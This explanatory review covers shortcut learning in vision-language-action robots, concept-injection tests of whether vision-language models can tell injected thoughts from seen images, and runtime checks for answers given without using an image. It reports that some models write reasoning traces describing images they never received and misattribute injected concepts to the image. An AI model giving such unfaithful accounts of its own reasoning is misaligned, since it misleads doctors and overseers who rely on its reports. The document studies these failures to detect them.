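A robot that returns to the soup's old place might be responding to the familiar scene or to the word "soup", since both appeared with the same movement in training. Zhang and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using five of LIBERO's Object tasks.

The first test swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. In 796 of 800 runs, five of the six VLAs closed the gripper where the requested object had stood in the training demonstrations. They never closed it on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old position in 121 of 200 runs and to the moved object in 42.

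They then left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it, choosing objects that were not where they had been in their own training demonstrations. Suppose a scene comes from the soup task and the butter is at the back, though it was on the right in its own demonstrations. When asked for the butter, the arm goes left if it repeats the soup task, right if it relies on where the butter was in training, and to the back if it locates the butter in the current scene.

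| Model | Runs | Place of the scene's usual task | Named object's training place | Named object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models mostly took what the researchers call a scene shortcut, in which the arm does the task that usually goes with the scene, regardless of the instruction. The π models took an instruction shortcut, in which the arm goes to where the named object stood in training. Only two of the 1,000 runs ended on the object named in the instruction.

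A robot that relies on the instruction shortcut would pass a test that changes only the request. Its arm moves to a different place when the tester asks for a different object, so it appears to understand. The error shows only when the named object is somewhere other than its place in training.

### When attention follows the object but the arm does not

π0.5's occasional reaches suggested that it could still locate a named object. Zhang and colleagues measured the attention from the words of an object's name to the patches of the camera image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Averaged over nine moved objects, attention to the named object was 6.4 times the image average, and it dropped to 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. For π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, attention to the named object stayed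 between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

The difference arose before any training on LIBERO. PaliGemma, the vision-language model that the three π models are built on, also attends to moved objects. The base version of π0.5 kept this ability through its training on robot data, while the base versions of π0 and π0-FAST lost it.

As with other attention maps, this doesn't show that the location affects what the model does. To test whether it does, the researchers cut the connections that could carry it. In π0.5, the image tokens and the words of the instruction can draw on each other, and both feed the action tokens, which represent the planned movement. The word "soup" can therefore affect the movement through two pathways. In the image-mediated pathway, image tokens draw on the word, and the action tokens then get the soup's location from the image tokens. In the direct pathway, the action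 tokens draw on the word itself. The researchers cut a pathway by setting its attention weights to zero in every layer, without changing the image or the instruction.

The table shows what happened in 200 runs with moved objects, using the stricter count of reaches.

| Pathway cut | Reached the moved object | Closed at the training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
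| Image-mediated | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The reaches disappeared without the image-mediated pathway, so π0.5 had been using the object's visible location in those runs. The words had also been moving the arm away from the object, since the reaches more than doubled without the direct pathway.

The count of 64 reaches understates the improvement. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where another object had been in training. The stricter count excludes reaches to those places but keeps the 80 runs from those tasks in the total. In the other 120 runs, the reach rate rose from 24% to 53%. The excluded reaches also explain how the robot could complete 81 tasks with only 64 counted reaches.

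On the original layouts, π0.5 reached the object in all 200 runs with nothing cut and in 199 with the direct pathway cut. In a repeat with 250 runs, it reached the object 249 times with the direct pathway cut and 213 times with the image-mediated pathway cut. Either pathway is usually enough when the object is where it was in training, so ordinary tests don't distinguish between them.

These results make it unlikely that the cuts worked merely by disturbing the model. Another experiment supports this. In it, the action tokens read a different object's instruction while the image tokens read the correct one. When the task was to pick up orange juice, the gripper first closed at the other object's training place in 16 of 50 runs. It never first closed there when the action tokens read the correct instruction or none. The effect was different for alphabet soup, where another object's instruction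 mainly stopped the arm from going to the soup's training place, as removing the instruction did.

The cuts don't completely separate perception from memory. With both cuts in place, the action tokens received no instruction, yet 160 of 200 first closes still landed at one of the two places where target objects had stood in training. The picture alone can therefore prompt a memorised movement. The direct pathway also carries some visual information, because the words already contain information from the image when the action tokens attend to them.

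π0 shows that the same outward failure can have another cause. It closed at the training place in 197 of 200 runs with nothing cut and in 198 with the direct pathway cut. Since its attention doesn't follow the moved object, removing the instruction shortcut leaves it with no good information about where to go.

### Strengthening one pathway and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned the cuts into a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance, which needs no further training. π0.5 plans a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps. At each step it predicts a velocity *v*, which tells it how to change the plan. The correction also calculates this velocity with each pathway cut. Subtracting these results from *v* gives the contribution of the image-mediated pathway, *v*<sub>g</sub>, and of the direct pathway, *v*<sub>d</sub>. It then uses

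$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

with *a* = 5 and *b* = 1. For the image-mediated pathway, it stops only the main camera's tokens from reading the object names.

Suppose the soup was on the left and is now on the right, and positive numbers mean movement to the right. The model normally predicts −2, which would move the arm left. It predicts −3 without the image-mediated pathway and −1 without the direct one, so the pathways contribute +1 and −1 respectively. The corrected value is −2 + 5 + 1 = 4, which moves the arm right.

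In the Object tasks with moved objects, the corrected robot reached the object in 52.6% of 500 runs, up from 22.0% for the original robot, and succeeded in 40.8%, up from 16.6%. It reached the object in 153 runs where the original hadn't, and the reverse never happened. Success on the original layouts fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

Part of the gain may come from tuning, since the researchers chose *a* and *b* using some of the tasks and starting positions in the test. On the 280 runs that used none of those tasks or starting positions, reaches rose from 18.2% to 42.5%, which is a better guide to how the method would perform elsewhere.

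The gains were also uneven. The robot went from 0 to 46 reaches in 50 runs for milk, but still never reached the salad dressing, ketchup or barbecue sauce. Naming the barbecue sauce drew no more attention to it than using another name did, so the method had no useful signal to strengthen. With π0, the method produced only 6 reaches in 500 runs.

A simpler method, which strengthens the effect of the whole instruction, raised reaches in the same tasks only to 26.6% and left success almost unchanged at 16.4%. For alphabet soup, reaches fell from 21 to 5 in 50 runs because the method strengthened the influence of the memorised place as well as the visible one. A robot that ignores a moved object may therefore perform worse if its developer simply makes it more responsive to language.

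### How instructions affect the planned movement

The experiments on π0.5 used names of objects it had seen in training. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, also tried names of objects that appear in no LIBERO scene. They tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 at 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations, altering the instruction in five ways: synonyms, more general words, opposite directions ("left" for "right"), absent objects and an empty instruction. They then used patching to measure how strongly each layer's response to the altered words affected the movement.

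Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had little effect on either model. In GR00T, the effect was almost the same as that of using a synonym. Giving the opposite direction or an empty instruction had a much larger effect. This fits the absent-target tests on the physical arm, because a model that took the object's absence into account should have planned a very different movement.

This result may be compatible with the instruction shortcut, where another object's name redirected π0.5's arm in most runs. Those names belonged to objects with a place in the training demonstrations. A name that never appeared there has no stored place to retrieve, so the model may rely on the scene instead. That would also explain why "xxx" led to normal execution in LIBERO-PRO. Wulff and Cangelosi found strong reactions to an empty instruction, but a change in the planned movement at one moment need not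 change how a whole run ends.

The results for GR00T are more reliable than those for π0.5. To save computing time, the researchers first used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from gradients without applying the patch. When they checked selected layers with real patches, the estimates matched the measured effects closely for GR00T (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09). For opposite directions in π0.5, the estimated and measured effects had different signs.

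The study also compared every prediction with the movement in the original demonstration. It therefore shows that "left" and "right" influence the movement, but not that the arm would go to the correct side after the change. Testing that would require live runs.

### When memorised movement is useful

Some knowledge of movement doesn't depend on the camera, and a robot benefits from having it. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models without images. They cut existing demonstrations into short actions, such as lifting or rotating, and paired each with a description. Their model learned from the descriptions and the robot's joint readings in 33,000 of these examples.

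After further training with images, the model did better than one without the image-free preparation. Combining the image-free examples with ordinary ones raised success on physical robots by 45.0 percentage points, to 83.3%, and on the simulated benchmark MetaWorld by 17.8 points, to 87.5%. Some of the gain could come from extra training of any kind. But image-free preparation alone worked better than preparation with ordinary demonstrations, which suggests that the descriptions of movement helped.

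Lin and colleagues state that a robot still needs vision to find objects and choose targets, so their defence covers how to lift a can but not where the can is. The results on moved objects support this distinction. In the moved Object tasks, π0.5 completed the task after 75% of its reaches. Its learned skill at lifting and placing therefore often worked in new positions once the arm got there, and the harm came from retrieving the old location along with the skill.

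A separate experiment shows that using the image isn't enough either. Lin and colleagues trained a VLA on short movements in a stated direction, then kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. With the original image, the model moved in the stated direction in 98% of 100 cases. This fell to 63% without an image, 66% with an unrelated image of the same scene, and 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction, where the model went the wrong way more often than not.

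The researchers conclude that the model relies too much on the image and too little on the instruction. The image may also be triggering a memorised movement, much as in the scene shortcut. A tester therefore has to check that the arm goes to the object, not just somewhere new.

### From simulated tables to physical robots

Simulation lets researchers repeat a run hundreds of times with objects in the same places, but LIBERO makes memorisation unusually easy. In its Object tasks, each target stood at one of only two places throughout training. A model trained in many kitchens would have fewer fixed places to memorise, so it might rely less on memory of where objects were.

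Different training can change the result. Other researchers trained a version of π0.5 to rely more on language, and it reached 78.8% of the moved objects in the same Object tasks. The standard models' low scores therefore reflect what they learned from narrow demonstrations, not a limit on every VLA. Zhang and colleagues used a single simulated arm, so their pathway results may not hold for other robots.

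The physical tests by Vo and colleagues show that clutter, changed backgrounds and requests for absent objects cause trouble outside simulation. But the tests measured pick-ups and completed tasks, not where the gripper first closed relative to the object's position in training, so they can't show whether the instruction shortcut also affects a physical arm.

Someone can test whether their own robot acts on the scene in front of it by marking several positions on the table, including some that no demonstration used, and choosing among them at random for each run. A separate camera can record where the gripper first closes, so the tester doesn't have to infer this from the outcome. The number of runs matters more here than in simulation, where runs are easier to repeat. If a robot picks up the wrong object in 15 of 20 runs, for example, its true rate could be between about 51% and 91%.

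## Asking the system what it saw and what it imagined

After an assistant reports fluid on an X-ray, a doctor can ask whether it saw the fluid or assumed it. This takes seconds and works with closed models. But the reply is evidence only if it depends on where the report of fluid actually came from. People also have trouble identifying the sources of what they report, and psychologists have studied how they deal with it.

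### How people tell perception from imagination

Reality monitoring is the ability to tell what one perceived from what one generated internally. Johnson's *Reality Monitoring* describes an experiment in which people heard that a spy threw a secret document into a fireplace. They were later likely to claim they had heard that the spy burned it, although the fire might not have been lit.

*Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) summarises an explanation of such errors that Marcia Johnson, one of its co-authors, set out with Carol Raye in 1981. Memories aren't labelled with their source, so people infer it from what the memory contains. Memories of real events usually hold more sensory detail, while memories of imagined events hold more traces of the mental work that produced them. The inference fails when real and imagined memories are alike. For example, people who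 imagine words in another speaker's voice are more likely to believe later that they heard them than people who imagine the words in their own voice. In a test with word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", Garrison and colleagues found that people more often mistook an imagined word for a presented one than the reverse.

The doctor's question is about an image that is present now, not a memory. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) studied this case in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* by asking people to imagine tilted stripes while watching flickering noise on a screen. On the tenth trial, without warning, a faint real pattern of stripes appeared in the noise. Of the people imagining stripes with the same tilt, 41% judged that the pattern was really there, compared with 25% of those imagining the opposite tilt.

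Dijkstra and Fleming explain this with a model in which the brain adds the imagined and perceived signals together and treats the result as real if it is strong enough:

$$V + wX > T$$

Here *V* is the strength of the imagined signal, *X* is the strength of the signal from the eyes, *w* is a weight and *T* is the "reality threshold". If the threshold is 2.5, an imagined signal of 2 and a weighted signal of 1 from the eyes add up to 3, so the person reports seeing real stripes. With an imagined signal of 2.7, the person would report them even with nothing on the screen. In a second experiment no pattern ever appeared, but 40 of 339 people reported one, and they rated their imagery as more vivid than the others did.

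The gap between 41% and 25% may be somewhat inflated. The researchers excluded people who reported the wrong tilt. Some of the people excluded from the opposite-tilt group may have mistaken their imagined stripes for real ones, a mistake that counted as a correct report in the same-tilt group. The second experiment doesn't depend on this comparison.

Strength is also an imperfect cue, because imagined scenes can be rich in detail (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026, *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*). The sense of having called up an image deliberately is imperfect too, because some images come to mind involuntarily.

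### Reasoning traces written without an image

Before answering, many systems write a reasoning trace that sets out the apparent steps towards the answer. If the trace mentions a blurred edge at the base of the left lung, a doctor may take this as proof that the model examined the X-ray.

But Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in traces written with an image and those written without one. When they had no image, the models often described one that would justify their answer and didn't mention that they were relying on the wording of the question. Even the text-only model that outscored radiologists on ReXVQA wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

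The researchers made these observations by reading the traces. A blinded test, in which radiologists sorted traces without knowing which were generated with an image, would be stronger evidence and might reveal differences that a casual reader misses.

A trace is evidence that a model used the film only if the model is more likely to produce such a trace when it uses the film than when it doesn't. Suppose a mention of a blurred edge appears in 80% of traces written using the film and 75% of traces written without it. Finding that mention then multiplies the odds that the model used the film by only 80/75, or about 1.07. A doctor can still use the trace to find errors by checking whether the edge is blurred, but even if it is, the model may have guessed.

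### Adding a known concept to the activations

To check a system's account of its sources, a tester has to know the true source. Concept injection makes this possible because the experimenter adds a chosen concept, such as "dog", to a model's activations, then asks the model what it sees and whether anything was added. Jack Lindsey used this method on text-only tasks in 2025, and the most capable Claude models detected and named about 20% of the injected concepts.

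Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, extended the method to vision-language models. To obtain a vector for "dog", they sent the model the request "Tell me about dog" and recorded its activations at the last position of one layer. They subtracted the average for 50 unrelated words and scaled the result to a length of one. They then added this vector, *v*, to the activations *h* in a test run:

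$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,v$$

The strength α is the length of the added vector relative to the original activations, so at α = 0.2 the added vector is one-fifth as long. For an injected "thought", they added the vector only from the start of the model's reply onwards, so the image tokens and the question contained no trace of the dog.

The prompt told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts, that some trials would have no injection, and that an injected thought was separate from the image. The model had to fill in three fields:

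- SEEN: one word for the main object in the image.
- INJECTED: yes or no.
- THOUGHT: one word for the injected concept.

The experiment had five conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers added | Image | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | Nothing | A neutral pattern or an object | False alarms and ordinary recognition |
| Thought | A concept, during the reply | Plain grey | Whether the model can report the concept |
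| Conflict | A concept, during the reply | An unrelated object | Whether it can keep the concept and the object apart |
| Image injection | A concept, at the image tokens | Plain grey | Whether it reports the concept as seen |
| Random | A random vector of the same relative strength | Plain grey | Whether any disturbance has the same effect |

If the researchers inject "dog" while the image is grey, the model should reply that it sees nothing, that there was an injection, and that the thought was "dog". The researchers call a reply clean if INJECTED is "yes", THOUGHT matches the injected concept and SEEN doesn't. A reply that gives "dog" as the object seen identifies the concept but wrongly attributes it to the image.

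### Which models could name the injected concept

Across 150 concepts, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave a clean reply in 34.7% of trials. With no injection, it reported one in only 3 of 972 trials. It never reported one when the injected vector was random, so a disturbance alone didn't produce these reports. The researchers chose the layer and strength using 50 of the concepts, but the rate on the other 100 was still 33.0%.

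An injected concept might simply make a word such as "dog" more likely to appear anywhere in the reply. To check this, the researchers repeated the injection but asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind. Gemma gave the exact word in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% in the original test. The abstract compares the 3.3% with 35%, but the 35% comes from a looser measure, which accepts a word if software rates it as closer in meaning to the injected concept than to any of the other 149. By that measure, the rate was 15.3% in these trials and 34.7% in the original test.

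Both gaps are too large to be chance. But the simpler prompt also left out the introduction about concepts and neural activity, which may have made the model more likely to name a concept. Keeping the introduction and asking only for the first word that comes to mind would rule this out.

The researchers also checked whether an injection makes the model say "yes" to everything. They asked 100 factual questions whose correct answer was "no", and the injections never changed Gemma's answer to "yes".

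Five other models did much worse. The table uses the exact measure for naming.

| Model | Reports an injected concept | Reports a random vector | Names the concept in a clean reply | Names it when not asked about thoughts | Reports the concept as seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 0.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 21.3% | 1.3% |
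| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0% | 21.3% | 5.3% | Not comparable | 48.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B detected injections more often than Gemma but could rarely name them. LLaVA's detections mean little because it reported random vectors almost as often as concepts. Size alone doesn't explain Gemma's lead, since Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more parameters, though it uses only about 3 billion of them per token.

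### When the model reports the wrong source

Gemma could name a concept but couldn't reliably tell where it came from. The image was plain grey in every trial, yet Gemma reported seeing the concept in 0% of trials at an injection strength of 0.1, 22.7% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. At the lowest strength it usually missed the injection, so only a narrow range of strengths produced correct reports.

A visible object almost eliminated those reports in Gemma. When the picture showed something unrelated to the injected concept, Gemma usually named the object correctly, but its rate of clean replies fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. With real photographs, tested on a smaller set of concepts, the rate fell from 41.7% to 1.9%. But in LLaVA, a visible object raised the rate from 6.7% to 16.0%. The results with visible objects matter more than the 34.7% for someone who wants to question a model about ordinary photographs.

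The wording of the prompt mattered just as much. When the prompt didn't say that an injected thought is separate from the image, clean replies fell to 10.0% and reports of seeing the concept rose to 65%. When the prompt asked about the injection before asking what was in the picture, no replies were clean.

With one paraphrase of the prompt, Gemma made the opposite error, reporting an injected thought for 93% of the pictures of objects when nothing had been injected. The thoughts it reported were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. The 3 false alarms in 972 trials therefore don't show that Gemma's reports of injected thoughts can be trusted under other wordings. InternVL falsely reported an injected thought on 150 of 151 pictures with the standard prompt.

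The researchers also injected concepts at the image tokens, using vectors derived from pictures. At layer 21, Gemma reported the concept as seen in 46.7% of trials and never reported an injection. Whether this is an error is debatable, because making the image tokens resemble those for a pizza gives the language model much the same evidence as a photograph of one would. The model may be unable to tell the two apart, just as it can't tell a current camera frame from a frozen one. The thought injections are the fairer test because the image tokens were still those of a grey picture.

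### Why "no" is weak evidence

If a model denies that anything was injected, the concept may still be available inside it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues compared activations from trials in which Gemma leaned towards "yes" on the injection question with those from trials in which it leaned towards "no", then added the difference at a later layer. With the prompt that asked about the injection first, clean replies rose from 0% to 38.7%, so the concept had been present in the model even though it had failed to report it.

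Only 12 trials had no injection, and one of those produced a false alarm, so the true false-alarm rate could be well above 30%. But false alarms wouldn't explain how the model named the right concept. The same intervention was useless with the standard prompt, where it raised false alarms to 83%. With a third prompt, based on Lindsey's, it produced more "yes" answers, but Gemma still reported the concept as seen about half the time and rarely named it as a thought.

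In another experiment, the researchers wrote the answer to "What is the main object?" for Gemma and asked whether it had intended that answer. It accepted 97% of the answers that matched the picture and rejected 99% of those that didn't. Injecting the wrong word's concept beforehand barely changed this, although Lindsey had found that such injections affected text models. Gemma may therefore have judged its intentions by checking the answer against the picture. If so, when a doctor asks "Did you really see fluid?", the model may judge the film again instead of reporting how it reached its first answer.

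### Injected objects in ordinary captions

The confusion occurs even when no one asks the model about its thoughts. For each of 108 photographs, the researchers chose an object that was absent according to the photo's annotations, then asked Gemma for a one-sentence caption. No caption mentioned the object without an injection, but 87% did when the researchers injected it at the image tokens.

Injecting the object during the reply had less effect. At strength 0.2, which had given the best thought reports, 5% of captions mentioned the object, compared with 42% at strength 0.4. Injecting random vectors or unrelated concepts never led to a mention of the object, so the captions reflected the specific concept the researchers had added.

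Yes-or-no questions revealed much less. When asked whether the absent object was in the photograph, Gemma answered "yes" 7% of the time without an injection and 12 to 19% with one, and unrelated or random vectors caused similar increases. A tester who checks for invented objects only with yes-or-no questions could therefore miss ones that appear in the system's descriptions.

### How far the comparison with people holds

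In both people and Gemma, a stronger internal signal was more likely to be taken for something seen. Dijkstra and Fleming's model would predict this, but the resemblance doesn't show that Gemma compares a signal with a reality threshold.

A strong injection may just push the word "dog" into the reply wherever a noun fits. SEEN was the first field in the standard prompt, so it was the first place for the word to appear. An unrelated field, such as one asking for any noun, would help test this. If "dog" appeared there as often as in SEEN, the model wouldn't be mistaking a thought for something it saw. The strongest injections also sometimes broke the required format, which suggests they disturbed the model more generally.

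The two experiments also differed in that researchers set the strength of Gemma's injection, while people rated the vividness of images they had produced themselves. A person asked to imagine stripes knows they were asked, and may use that knowledge as well as vividness to judge what is real. Gemma had no comparable record of generating the injected dog, because its own processing hadn't produced it.

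Because the concept was injected artificially, the experiment is also limited as evidence about ordinary errors. If a model describes a kettle that isn't in a photograph of a kitchen, its associations with kitchens may have activated something like the injected concept. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues show that such activity could produce the error, but they didn't measure how often it does.

### Whether a fact came from the image or the text

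A doctor may also want to know whether the assistant found the fluid on the film or read about it in the referral note. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, call a model's ability to tell such sources apart source-modality monitoring. Unlike reality monitoring, it concerns two real inputs, which the model may confuse even if it has invented nothing.

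Researchers tested 11 vision-language models on tasks that required information from one particular source. To find the right source, a model has to connect a word such as "image" in the request with the actual image in its input. It can use syntactic signals, which come from how the input is arranged, or semantic signals, which come from what the content means. Both mattered, but semantic signals tended to outweigh syntactic ones when the two sources had very different content.

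Relying on meaning to identify where information came from works well when pictures and text contain their usual kinds of information. It could fail when a note reads like a description of an X-ray. If the note mentions a "blurred edge at the base of the left lung", which a model would normally get from an image, the assistant might attribute that finding to the X-ray.

A tester can check this by putting the finding in only one source at a time. In one version the film shows fluid and the note doesn't mention it, and in the other the note mentions fluid and the film is clear. After each answer, the tester asks where the finding came from. Both versions are necessary, because a system that always replies "from the film" would be right every time in the first. Adding cases where neither source contains the finding would also help, because "neither" would then sometimes be the correct reply.

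Developers could try to build in the source labels that human memories lack. *Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) sketches a design in which additional networks take the activations of the main one as input and estimate the probability that each representation reflects the outside world. The rest of the system could then use these estimates as labels. Developers could train the additional networks using cases where the truth is known, or by comparing one sense with another, such as checking a sound against what the camera shows.

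The proposal is only a sketch, and a tag could be wrong in the same way as a verbal report. A network trained to recognise random internal noise might still fail to flag a coherent but false image of a pizza. Concept injection would be a good way to test such tags, because the experimenter would know which signals were false.

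## Checking single answers while a system is in use

Unlike a tester, a doctor using the system doesn't know the correct answer and can't repeat a question hundreds of times. The doctor has one X-ray, one report and perhaps a few seconds. A check at this stage is used to decide whether to release the report, add a warning or withhold it. The check can fail by letting a mirage through or by blocking a good answer about a valid image (a "false abstention").

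### Logging what reached the model

The simplest check needs no AI. For each request, software can record whether a file arrived, whether it decoded into a picture of the expected size, and which patient and time it belongs to. It can also store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. If two requests in a row have the same fingerprint, the camera may have frozen or the screenshot may be old.

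The log has to cover every step from upload to the model. Asadi and colleagues warn that an image can be lost inside a processing pipeline, or in a workflow where one AI agent passes work to another. The upload page would then correctly record a file that the model never received.

A few pixel statistics can catch blank files. A black rectangle, for example, has no variation in brightness. But even a perfect log shows only that the right picture reached the model, which may still have answered without using it. Four other methods are meant to check whether the model used the picture.

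| Method | When it works | What it needs | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the question with the image | Before the answer | The question and image | An image that doesn't fit the question |
| Repeating the question without the image | After the answer | Extra runs of the model | An answer that stays the same without the image |
| Reading attention | During the answer | The model's attention weights | An object that the model may have inferred from its own earlier words |
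| Training the model to decline | Before release | The ability to train the model | A blank or unsuitable image |

### Comparing the question with the image

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, check whether an image fits a question before the VLM answers. Their method, TC-LIA, uses a separate copy of CLIP, the model that scores how well text fits a picture. It works as follows:

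1. CLIP converts the question into a vector.
2. At each layer of CLIP's image encoder, TC-LIA measures the similarity between the question and every patch of the image, and averages the ten highest values.
3. It calculates the average for the later layers (*late*), the rise from the earlier layers to the later ones (*gain*) and the trend across all layers (*slope*).
4. It combines these with *f*, the similarity between the question and the whole image:

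$$\text{score} = 0.50f + 0.25\,\text{late} + 0.15\,\text{gain} + 0.10\,\text{slope}$$

If the score is too low, the system withholds the answer. Patches relevant to the question are expected to match it better in deeper layers. The image checks take about 0.17 seconds, while the VLM takes 2.7 seconds to answer.

Tests of TC-LIA used 14 vision-language models and 19,004 samples. Each question appeared with its own image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field and a black image. Without a check, the mirage rate was between 57.3% and 75.0%, and TC-LIA cut it to 7.5%.

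These rates are shares of all the samples, including those with valid images. Three-quarters of the samples had an unsuitable image, so the highest possible rate was 75%, and a rate of 7.5% means that TC-LIA accepted one unsuitable image in ten. It sorted only 83.5% of the samples correctly. The 16.5% it got wrong includes the 7.5% that were unsuitable images it accepted. If the other 9% were all valid images that it rejected, it rejected 36% of the valid images. The true figure is probably close to that, because Miah and colleagues report that most errors were confusions between related and unrelated images.

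Tracking the layers seems to add little, so a simpler check might do just as well. The combined score separated valid images from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.814, while the similarity between the question and the whole image reached 0.824 by itself.

TC-LIA is much better at rejecting a street scene than at rejecting another patient's X-ray. With the blank-image check included, its AUC was 0.905 for wrong images from another field and 0.740 for those from the same field. On the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, its AUC was 0.497 for wrong X-rays, no better than guessing. The question "Is there fluid in the left lung?" fits every chest X-ray, so comparing it with the image can't show whose chest it is, though checking the patient's identity in the log can.

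The method also cannot detect a model that ignores a suitable image, because it never examines how the VLM reaches its answer. *ECG Mirage* (2026) describes a model given an electrocardiogram (ECG) to help predict intensive-care admission and clinical deterioration. After extra training with a common method called LoRA, the model performed about equally well with the patient's own ECG, another patient's ECG or none, yet a relevance check would have approved the patient's own ECG every time.

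Another training method made the model depend more on the ECG. The resulting model's balanced accuracy for intensive-care admission was 70.6% with the right ECG, 16.5 points higher than with the wrong one. But the LoRA version, which barely depended on the ECG, predicted better overall, so a hospital choosing between them on accuracy alone would have picked it.

### Repeating the question without the image

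To test whether an answer depends on the image, the system can ask the same question without it and compare the replies. AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), the cardiac system from the companion study that Asadi and colleagues cite, does this while in use. It has separate models for ECGs, heart ultrasound and cardiac MRI, and a coordinating program that checks their answers in three steps:

1. It rephrases the question three times and compares the answers.
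2. It asks the question without the image and flags the answer if the model is similarly confident and says much the same thing.
3. It calculates a confidence score from how well the rephrased versions agree and how far the answers with and without the image differ. If the score is low, it refuses to answer or adds a warning.

Each step can catch inventions that the other misses. If a model invents something different each time, its answer without the image will differ from the original even though neither answer came from the image. Rephrasing the question can expose this because the answers may disagree. If the model always invents the same thing, its answers to the rephrased questions will agree, but removing the image can expose the invention because the answer stays the same.

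Rephrasing the question is a weak check by itself. Miah and colleagues tested a version of this check on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with four paraphrases, and it distinguished valid images from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.550. A model can answer consistently because the image is clear or because the model has a strong prior.

AshleyLab reports a mirage rate of 0% for the whole system, compared with about 38% for GPT-5 Thinking and 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think. According to Asadi and colleagues, the individual cardiac models do produce mirages, so the improvement comes from the checks. But a missing image is the easiest case for this design, because the original request and the one without the image are then identical, and their answers should match unless the model's output varies by chance. If the 0% comes from tests with missing images, it is weak evidence of how the system handles images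 that are present but ignored. The 0% also has to be weighed against how often the system refuses valid images, since a system that refused everything would score 0% too.

The method's main weakness is that it treats predictable answers as suspicious, as do the labels used to train the mirage probes. It would flag a report of clear lungs that was based on the X-ray if the model would have said the same without it. GPT-5.1's results on MicroVQA suggest how often this could happen. If its published scores come from the same runs, a check that flagged every answer that stayed the same without the image would have flagged at least 40% of its correct answers.

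The check also passes a report based on the prior when the model can detect that an image is missing but doesn't use the images it receives, because the two replies then differ. This will probably happen more often as developers train models to detect missing images.

Comparing against other images instead of no image avoids that problem but takes more computation. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's prediction for the actual image with its average prediction for a fixed set of other images. This required 80 extra runs for a dataset with 80 kinds of object. The best version had an average AUC of 0.822 for detecting invented objects. The paper then looked for a method that needed no extra runs.

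### Reading attention while the model writes

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues, who include researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, developed the Prelim Attention Score (PAS). It measures how much attention an object's name gives to the words the model has already written:

$$\text{PAS}(y_k) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j=m+1}^{k-1} A^{(h)}(k,j)$$

Here *y<sub>k</sub>* is the token being scored, *H* is the number of attention heads in the layer, *m* is the number of tokens in the input, and *A*<sup>(*h*)</sup>(*k*, *j*) is the attention from position *k* to position *j* in head *h*. Suppose a model writes "a table with two cups and a bottle". If 20% of the attention from "cups" and 45% of the attention from "bottle" goes to the earlier words, their scores are 0.20 and 0.45, so "bottle" is more suspect.

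The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, three older models with about 7 billion parameters, to describe nearly 11,000 photographs in detail. They compared the objects each description mentioned with a list of objects known to be in the photograph. PAS had an average AUC of 0.850, while the best other method, which used attention to the image, had 0.803.

The researchers explain the result by suggesting that models sometimes switch to relying on their own words instead of the image. But length could explain part of it. A longer description gives the model more earlier words to attend to, so the score tends to rise as the description grows. If models also invent more objects towards the end, a high score may partly show that the word came late. The researchers found that attention to the request in the same layer detected invented objects almost as well as attention to the earlier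 words (AUCs of 0.847 and 0.848), which would make sense if both mainly tracked length. Comparing real and invented objects at the same position in a description would help show how much of the result is due to length.

PAS also can't assess the first token of an answer. With no earlier words to sum over, the score is always zero, which normally suggests that the answer is safe. A reply of "Yes" to a question about fluid would therefore pass whether or not the model used the film. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tested only descriptions and left question answering and errors about colours and other attributes to later work. Los Alamos Daily Post's *Seeing Or Guessing?* (2026), which carries the laboratory's announcement, mentions medical imaging only as an eventual use.

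PAS needs the model's attention weights, so a hospital that uses a closed commercial model can't calculate it. Like other detectors of invented objects, it also isn't designed to identify correct guesses, because the benchmark counts any object that is present as real.

### Training the model to decline

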